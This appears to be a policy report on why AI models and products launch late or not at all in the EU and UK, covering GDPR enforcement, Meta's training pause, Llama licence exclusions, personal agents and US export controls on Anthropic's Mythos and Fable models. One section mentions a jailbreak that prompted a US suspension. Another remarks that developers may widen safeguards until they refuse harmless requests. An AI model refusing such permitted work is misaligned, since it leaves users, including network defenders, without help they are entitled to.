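European regulators may have been stricter as well as slower. Arnal reports that the Irish authority was responsible for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU in 2023, most of them against Meta. Meta therefore had more to fear from the Irish regulator than from the British one, even under identical wording. It also faced the DMA in the EU, which did not apply in the UK. The consumer association in Cologne argued that the training broke the DMA's limits on combining personal data from different services. The court disagreed, but Meta could not have been sure in June 2024 that it would.

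The final terms suggest that strictness explains only part of the gap. In both places Meta had to inform users clearly, simplify the objection form and allow more time. It did not have to ask for consent in either place, although noyb had demanded it. The EU's published list is longer, particularly on filtering and risk assessment, so some of the extra months may have produced better safeguards. But the ICO has published little about its talks, so the two sets of terms are hard to compare in detail.

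A mistake in training on users' posts would have been hard to undo. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned users that objecting later would not remove their data from a model already trained on it. Meta also planned to train open-weight models on the posts, so it had a strong reason to wait when a regulator seemed likely to intervene.

Fratta complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on data from European users. When the ICO refused to publish its correspondence, it said that it had written to both companies to ask about their use of personal data, whereas Meta had approached the regulator itself. All three companies faced the same unclear law, but only Meta, which had announced its plan to users and consulted regulators in advance, had to stop. A developer might conclude that it is safer to train first and answer questions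 afterwards.

Meta could also have chosen a different legal basis. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* reports that noyb responded to the pause by saying Meta could go ahead if it asked users for valid consent. Meta presumably expected too few of them to agree, so it delayed partly because it wanted more data than it could have collected with consent.

The history of the assistant gives more reason to doubt Meta's account. In June 2024 the company said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe without training on local data. But RTÉ's *Meta AI introduces 'significant measures' to improve data protection* reports that Meta announced the European launch in March 2025. Training on local data did not begin until two months later. Meta may have decided that the assistant was good enough without local data, or it may have withheld the assistant to put pressure on regulators. The Irish regulator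 had also been examining the assistant itself for some months, which could have delayed the launch regardless of the training.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also asked whether companies had strategic reasons for several late launches beyond the laws they cited. Slow coordination among European authorities best explains why Meta started training late, but it explains the late launch of the assistant less well. Arnal's broader claim about new technology in the EU rests on few cases.

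### Threads

Meta's social network Threads also reached the UK and the EU at different times. Meta launched it in the US on 5 July 2023 and in the EU on 14 December, 162 days later. Markeviciute's *Consumer waiting game* gives privacy concerns as a likely cause of the delay. British users could join at the same time as Americans, so the general rules of the GDPR don't explain this delay on their own either.

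Threads is a weaker test than the training plan because the DMA affected it more directly. People signed up with their Instagram accounts, and the DMA restricts how a gatekeeper combines data from separate services. The December launch came after Meta was designated a gatekeeper that September and before its duties began the following March. Meta may have waited because it was uncertain how the Commission would classify its services. It may also have needed five months to adapt the product to rules it already understood. The EU version let people browse without creating a profile, so Meta did at least some of this work.

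No regulator had publicly paused Threads, and no public ruling on it preceded the launch. Without such an event, the dates cannot show whether Meta was waiting for information, avoiding a strict rule or building a different version.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to answer Meta's question. The Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed duties under the AI Act, also included changes to the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), but those have not become law.

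The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would add an article stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers' use of this basis has been legally contested. The Council also wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

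The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council, so the wording could still change considerably. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political groups were still far apart in early October and that campaigners were attacking the AI rule as a blanket permission. noyb, which had complained about Meta's plan, said the change would create massive loopholes (*AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, 2026).

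The Council's version would remove most of the doubt about whether legitimate interests can ever justify AI training, but the balancing test would remain, and national authorities could still apply it differently. The change would therefore solve only part of the problem Arnal describes, which is mainly that many authorities interpret the law and take a long time to agree. Until the negotiations end, the proposal also gives companies that have not begun training on Europeans' data a new reason to wait. Meta has less reason to stop, because it has already changed its plan to satisfy the Irish regulator and a final text like the Council's would strengthen its position.

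## The record of delayed and withheld AI models

Meta, which was behind both the training plan and Threads, had more reason than most developers to fear European regulators. The broadest evidence on other developers is GovAI's study of 375 large language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Most were released in Europe at the same time as in the United States, but 11% were released late or not at all in the EU, as were 7% in the UK.

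### How the study counted releases and causes

GovAI took the US release of each model as its baseline and recorded whether users in the EU and the UK got the model later or not at all. It then judged the most likely main cause of each delay or absence from public sources, which for a company's private decisions are mostly press reports and the company's own statements. GovAI calls its judgments tentative and accepts that one delay may have several causes.

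The study attributes 56 of its 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, which leaves three in neither group. It probably counts each region separately, so that a model delayed or withheld in both appears twice, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to almost 68. If so, regulation was the main cause of a delay or non-release in about 7.5% of the 750 possible regional launches.

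Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the other three companies' combined rates must be below the overall averages. If Meta had made a fifth of the releases, for example, the others' combined EU rate would be about 7%. The overall figure therefore depends on how many models each company released as well as on European law.

Delays became less common, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and of the two explanations, only this one involves less regulatory uncertainty.

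Waiting may also have become more expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Ball was criticising US restrictions, but a late European launch also leaves developers less of that period to sell in Europe. The prospect of losing that revenue could reduce delays even if the law stayed equally unclear.

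The lack of delays in early 2026 is also only partly reassuring, because developers released several models that year to selected organisations only. These models don't count as late in Europe, since the American public can't use them either.

### Data protection and the AI Act

According to GovAI, data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. One likely reason is that a photograph or voice recording can identify someone who is not named in the data, which makes personal details harder to filter out. Live video also captures passers-by who have not agreed to be recorded.

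The study attributes the difference between the EU and the UK to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Aggressive enforcement makes a law stricter in practice, while slow clarification prolongs uncertainty. GovAI does not say how many of the 56 regulatory cases were due to each, so uncertainty may have been the main cause of far fewer than 56.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers warned enforcement might create new barriers. The EU's review of its copyright rules could create another, according to Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe,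 study says*.

When OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the EU, it was probably not waiting for clarity on the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, although observers could easily suspect the Act. OpenAI launched the feature in the UK in early October 2024 but left out the EU, and Euronews suggested the GDPR as a possible reason. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed to the AI Act, whose ban covers workplaces and schools and might affect a model that can detect emotion in a voice. OpenAI launched the feature in the EU later that month, before the ban took effect in February 2025 and before the Commission had published guidelines on it.

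### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. The model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Software developers in the EU could use it through the API immediately, but the web app did not open there until 14 May. GovAI found no other case in which the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the UK never had to.

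Consumers in the EU waited about ten months for the Claude app, which Anthropic had opened to the US and the UK in July 2023. The last 71 days of that wait came after the release of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched in Europe and the US on the same day. This fits the theory that a developer pays most of the cost of entering a region once and can then launch later models there quickly.

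It is less clear that Anthropic was waiting for information. The European Data Protection Board published its first report on ChatGPT later in May, after Anthropic had launched. Ordinary preparation by a young company could explain the delay just as well.

For the EU as a whole, the loss was limited. Europeans could use Opus through other companies' products, and 71 days is less than 6% of the time between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the end of the study. But the same delay would matter more now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The index is too imprecise to identify the best model when the top scores are close. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has a score of 154, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4.

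### The multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a Llama model that could handle video, audio, images and text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. A month earlier the company had paused its plan to train on European users' posts. The Llama decision is one of the clearest examples of a developer giving regulatory uncertainty as its reason for withholding a model.

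Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024. Two of its main models accepted images, and two smaller ones handled only text. The terms of use withheld rights to the image models, but not the text models, from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there.

The terms made an exception for end users. An American company could build a product on the image models and sell it to people in France, but a French start-up could not build the same product. The exclusion therefore harmed European developers more than European consumers. It did not cover the UK, although British data protection law was much the same.

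Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with the same exclusion. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* described the models as released everywhere except Europe, though the terms again excluded only the EU. This time every model accepted images, so EU companies lost access to the whole family.

Meta released Llama 4 more than three months after the European Data Protection Board published its opinion on AI models, but still excluded European companies. If Meta had only been waiting for that opinion, it would presumably have dropped the exclusion. It may have thought the opinion left too many questions unanswered, or it may have had little reason to change the terms. Downloads earn Meta little directly, so excluding European companies cost it much less than withholding a paid service would have.

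Clearer law may have strengthened the case for excluding the EU. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act protect developers that clearly exclude the EU. A company that builds such a developer's model into a product sold there takes on the provider's duties instead.

### How the record compares with the theory

Real options theory predicted that APIs would arrive before consumer apps, as happened with Claude 3 Opus. Dots partly fits the prediction. OpenAI served European businesses before individual subscribers, but both groups used an app.

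The theory predicted that developers of open weights would either wait a long time to release them anywhere or exclude one region in the licence. Meta excluded the EU in the licence for its multimodal model. But in July 2024, within days of saying it would withhold that model, Meta released the text-only weights of Llama 3.1 in the EU. It could not recall those weights either, and their training data also included personal information. The permanence of a release can therefore explain Meta's choice only if text and images also differed in legal risk.

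After the Board's opinion, Meta launched its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, 18 months after the US launch according to TechRepublic, but excluded the EU from Llama 4 in April. The theory predicts this difference, since Meta could withdraw the assistant but not Llama 4's weights once released. But Meta also stood to gain more from an assistant used by millions of Europeans than from releasing the weights there.

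Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside GovAI's sample, also put a model online before releasing its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was available online from 16 July 2026 and that its weights followed 11 days later. This order fits the theory, but 11 days is too short to learn much about the law.

The UK fared better than the EU despite its smaller market, as it did with Meta's training plan. This suggests that faster clarification of the rules can matter more than market size.

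The gradual fall in delays is weaker evidence that legal uncertainty caused them than a burst of launches after a ruling would be, because growing commercial experience would produce the same trend. A better test would be to list the products companies were withholding before each ruling and record which ones launched soon afterwards.

### What the count leaves out

Companies may blame regulation when the problem is a shortage of servers or an unfinished product. They may also blame it to influence lawmakers, as experts suggested to Euronews. Taylor Wessing (2024) found it unclear how Apple's stated concerns about the DMA were linked to its withholding of Apple Intelligence features from the EU in 2024. Conversely, a company negotiating with a regulator may prefer not to blame it in public, even when regulation caused the delay.

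The main finding would hold despite many such errors. If GovAI were wrong about 22 of the 56 cases it attributed to regulation, regulation would still account for half of the 68 cases and remain the most common cause. The study's split between unclear law and strict law is much less reliable, because a company can call any rule it dislikes unpredictable.

The percentages give every model and every delay the same weight, so a small Llama model for phones counts as much as Claude 3 Opus, and a week's delay counts as much as a permanent exclusion. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules. To do that, they would also need to know how long each delay lasted, how many people it affected and whether a good substitute was available.

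A count of models also misses features and weakened versions. According to TechRepublic, Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, were available in only eight EU member states in April 2025, and had arrived there nine months later than in the US. A count of models would show no delay if a company launched an assistant in Europe on time but without its memory feature.

The regional gaps could also understate the effect of European law because the study uses the US as its baseline. If European law leads a developer to postpone a model worldwide, Europeans wait no longer than Americans, so the study does not count the delay. The theory predicts that this is most likely for open weights.

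*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when it became available online, when its weights were released, and when a particular group of users could run it. With these dates for each region, researchers could see which stage a delay began at. They would still need separate records for features.

### Agents since June 2026

The best-documented gaps since the study ended concern personal agents. Google left Europe out of its launch of Gemini Spark in July, and Apple withheld its new Siri. Meta and OpenAI then launched rival agents within three weeks of each other.

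| Agent | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 8 September | Late November | 7 December |
| Dots, Pro plan | 29 September | 2 December | 2 December |
| Dots, Business Premium plan | 29 September | 29 September | 29 September |

Like many drug companies, Meta launched first in its home market, the US. Canadians could not initially download Muse, its personal AI agent, as Quintet (2026) noted in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*. By early November, Muse had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

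Regulators clearly affected the British version of Meta Muse. Meta changed its terms of use after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, and made a voluntary commitment on monitoring to the data protection regulator. But the CMA did not say which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Other developers can therefore learn little from the case, just as they could learn little from Meta's private talks over its training plan.

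Meta launched its Muse AI agent in the EU two weeks after launching it in the UK, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*. The EU waited 90 days in all, and the UK, which has neither the AI Act nor the DMA, waited for all but the last two weeks of that time. Those laws therefore probably explain little of the delay, unless Meta was working on separate problems for the two markets at the same time.

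Adults in the EU can choose which accounts Muse may read and, separately, whether Meta may use their conversations to help train its models. They can also approve emails and purchases before the agent acts, according to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Building and testing such controls takes time even when the law is clear. Meta launched Muse in the EU while doubts remained about privacy and the agent's access to data, Hutchinson reported in *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (2026).

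The date of the Dots launch in Europe partly supports OpenAI's explanation that it was short of computing capacity. On the same day, OpenAI opened Dots worldwide to subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A company that had just gained capacity might well do both at once. Competition may also explain the timing, since Muse had reached the UK the week before and reached the EU five days later. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, had been available as a research preview since 21 October but had not reached European consumers by 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

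A product's absence from a region can also delay other products there. On 19 November OpenAI began introducing a redesigned ChatGPT mobile app that gave each user's dot its own tab. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that the rollout began only where Dots was available and left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The new layout itself posed no obvious legal problem. In October OpenAI had also begun testing a feature that let users text their dots, but only for Pro subscribers in the US.

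These delays are consistent with GovAI's finding that no public model release was late in early 2026, because developers can offer a model in Europe on time and still withhold an agent built on it. Agents are also more likely to be delayed because they are a new kind of consumer product and read email and calendars containing information about people who never agreed to have it read.

### AI Act enforcement since August

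There is little sign that the Commission's new enforcement powers affected the autumn launches. For example, the Act's duties on general-purpose models do not explain why individual Europeans had to wait for Dots, because those duties apply equally to the service for businesses, which OpenAI offered from the first day.

Some developers seem to have kept selling models without fully meeting their duties. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, checked the summaries of training data that the Act requires. Its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, found that 20 were missing and many of the 39 published ones were incomplete. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large and regularly updated collection of web pages, but did not say which version they had used. A developer that expects weak enforcement at first may prefer to publish a thin summary, or none,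 rather than give up European customers.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies use internally and never release. If so, a developer that already uses a model internally avoids less regulation by withholding it from European customers.

Four months is too short to rule out an effect, particularly since developers had known the enforcement date for two years and could prepare for it. They also learned nothing new from the date about how the Commission would interpret the law. They will learn more from the Commission's first decisions against providers, which could lead them either to release products they are holding back or to withhold more.

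## Releases restricted for national security

Europeans have also lacked access to frontier models for reasons largely unrelated to European law. In April 2026 Anthropic judged one of its models too dangerous to sell to the public anywhere and chose who could use it. In June the US government ordered the company to end all foreigners' access to two newer models. GovAI's count of delayed releases includes neither event.

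### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan a general release because it still needed better safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs.

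The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The launch partners were all American, and Anthropic did not name the other 40, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

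The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results the following Monday in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its tests, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

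Authorities in the EU had no such results of their own. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company.

The Decoder blames this on the EU's lack of a body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring made it hard to recruit specialists. This difference may explain why Anthropic went to the British first. It explains less convincingly why Anthropic left out every EU authority, since OpenAI offered the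 AI Office a similar model a month later.

The EU also had little legal power to insist on access. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the EU market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS found it unclear whether the Act covered a model that was unavailable in the EU but that someone might use to attack software there. Even if it did, the Commission had no power until August to fine a provider for refusing to let it evaluate a model. A developer that keeps a dangerous model off the market can therefore keep it away from European regulators. But Anthropic withheld the model from the American public too, so avoiding the AI Act is unlikely to have been its main reason.

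### OpenAI's offer and ENISA's long wait

OpenAI moved quickly to fill the gap. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former UK chancellor who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model for finding security flaws. The model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was in limited preview for vetted security teams. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would extend access to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office. Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica had already used GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

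Anthropic's talks with the EU went more slowly. The week before OpenAI's offer became public, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

Both companies released their models through trusted access, so this form of release does not have to exclude Europe. It becomes a regional barrier when a developer starts with its existing partners, most of which are likely to be in its home country. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer access, because its main rival had left many customers waiting. TechRepublic inferred from the British institute's tests that GPT-5.5 would protect European institutions about as well as Mythos. If so, being excluded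 from Mythos did limited harm to the organisations that OpenAI accepted.

Anthropic agreed at the end of May to let ENISA become the first EU body to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

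ENISA then waited until September. On the 10th, Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Selected partners had by then been using Mythos 5 for three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). The agency still had no access to a newer version, 5.1 (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

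Several things could explain the three months. ENISA may have needed time to meet the security requirements. The US order of 12 June also interrupted the programme, and Anthropic then had to coordinate with the US government before readmitting international partners. The Commission's new powers may have given Anthropic a reason to finish the talks, but access came more than five weeks after those powers took effect, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

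Two weeks after ENISA got access, the British advantage seemed to be shrinking. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the AI Security Institute would not receive the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute's technical ability had presumably not fallen since April. Such ability may help an agency get access, but an agency with no legal right to test a model can lose that access at any time.

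Anthropic has since made selection more formal. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 and future models. This should reduce the regional barrier if Anthropic judges European and American security teams by the same standard, because European teams no longer have to be among the company's existing contacts.

### The order of 12 June

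On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version. It covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.

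| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US government approves access for selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Public access restored worldwide | Selected US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model. Unlike when a launch is withheld from Europe, American customers lost both models too. Only the return of Mythos 5 was staggered by country. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to it before any foreign partner.

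The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other models on sale could do the same things without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier releases. It still wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

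The order came without a stated reason, so observers could only guess at the motive. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball saying he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. The jailbreak and the dispute could both have mattered, and other developers would need to know which did, because a developer can fix a weak safeguard but may have no technical way to avoid an order that punishes it for a political disagreement.

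### What changed before access returned

Anthropic has described only one technical change, and it was small. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

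Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the testers. The company would also notify the government of serious jailbreaks and provide computing capacity for government research. Some of these promises continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

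Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to restoring access. His letter, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is vague enough that the controls could return even if Anthropic met every commitment.

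Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had built a new safeguard, submitted it for government testing and persuaded the government to lift the controls. Losing all revenue from its newest models gave the company a strong reason to hurry. But it might have fixed the problem just as quickly without a suspension, since it had expected people to find some jailbreaks and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover, could identify the same software flaws. Comparing Anthropic's response with what the developers of those models changed in the same weeks would be a better test of whether the suspension made a difference.

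The new classifier also probably did little to make the public safer. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could do, and the government's letter contained nothing that could confirm or refute this. If Anthropic is right, the suspension produced a narrow fix and made the model somewhat less useful to programmers. Earlier government testing could be a more valuable result, but only if the testers find problems the company would have missed.

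### Testing before release under unpublished rules

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The section on testing explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

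The voluntary scheme offered little protection against the directive, which used separate export control powers. Advance testing had not protected Fable 5 either. Before its launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the British institute and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

The framework became final in August but did little to reduce the uncertainty for outsiders. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether participation would really be voluntary. The White House then decided to show the details only to selected companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The details were still secret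 in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves classified, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them. Those reasons do not obviously apply to deadlines, grounds for refusal or any appeal process. A European start-up deciding whether to build a product on an American model cannot find out how likely a delay is.

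The US government has also delayed a release without issuing a formal order. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and postponed the full public launch. Sam Altman said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. A request is easier to refuse than an order, but this one came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model, which would have made refusing harder.

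### Planning a release after an unexplained order

The directive showed other developers that the government could suspend a model, but not what would prevent a suspension. They have little reason to wait for an answer, since there is no known date when one will come, but they can learn more by showing the government a model before launch.

The cost of doing so depends on how long the review takes. If a model earns the same amount every day until a fixed date when it becomes obsolete, a review that delays its launch by 30 days costs 30 days of sales, while a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's costs 19. Even a developer certain of a 19-day suspension would therefore rather launch immediately. Reviews make commercial sense if they run alongside the developer's own final tests, or if the developer fears a much longer suspension. That fear is reasonable, since Anthropic could not know in June that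 its models would return within three weeks.

Developers may also make their safeguards broader than necessary. Anthropic had already set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. If one narrow jailbreak can take a product off the market, the developer has an incentive to block even more of these requests, even though some come from people defending their own networks.

Another likely response, checking users' nationality, would matter more to Europeans. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and how requests reach restricted models. In June, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so Americans and Europeans both had an interest in ending the controls. If developers build reliable nationality checks, they could obey the next directive without disabling the model for Americans. The government would then face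 fewer complaints from domestic customers, and Europeans could lose access for longer.

### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict what its developers send abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. A French company could therefore keep using a restricted model on servers in China, but might need a Chinese licence to run it in its own data centre. The US directive, by contrast, barred foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's control.

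The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. But even a simple licence could delay the release of a new model's weights, and exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Europeans who see Chinese open models as insurance against American restrictions can rely on the copies they already have, but they can be less sure of getting the next generation.

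### American security policy and European regulation compared

Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that ENISA spent weeks asking a private American company for access to Mythos, and that the US then shut the models down overnight without consulting Europe. On this view, American security policy now threatens European access more than the EU's own laws do.

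The argument is strongest for the most capable models. The Claude 3 Opus app reached the EU late, but developers there could use the API in the meantime. The June order, by contrast, cut off both apps and APIs. European governments can clarify or amend their own laws, as they did with the Digital Omnibus, but they have no vote on a US directive and no obvious court in which to challenge one.

For ordinary products, European regulation has probably caused more delay than American national security restrictions. Meta's exclusion of EU companies from Llama 4 has no end date. Fable 5, by contrast, was unavailable for 19 days, after three days on sale, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Agents such as Muse took far longer to reach the EU, although the cause is less clear. The American record consists mainly of one directive and one request in a single month, which is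 too little to estimate how often such restrictions will recur.

The exclusion from Mythos Preview is weak evidence for the argument, because Anthropic chose the first partners itself. The US government's influence over such choices has since grown through the executive order and the conditions for restoring Mythos 5. The harm from being left out may also be temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. European defenders could then get such a model from another company, but so could the attackers they had hoped to prepare for.

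## Withholding products to put pressure on regulators

A developer can do little about a US export control directive, but if a regulator would accept its product on certain conditions, it can bargain by withholding the product. A company that does this hopes to change the law or soften its enforcement, whereas in real options theory the company is waiting for news about a law it cannot influence. Critics have accused Apple of using this tactic since June 2026, when it announced that EU iPhones would not get its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI.

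### When withholding a launch pays

Withholding a product puts pressure on regulators only if users miss it. People miss a service they already use more than one they have only read about, so withdrawing a product should put more pressure on a regulator than never launching it. The pressure is weaker when users have good substitutes.

For withholding a product to put pressure on a regulator, users must also blame the regulator for the delay. A company can encourage this by naming the law when it announces the delay, but the regulator can answer that the company chose not to launch. Few users know enough about the law to judge who is right.

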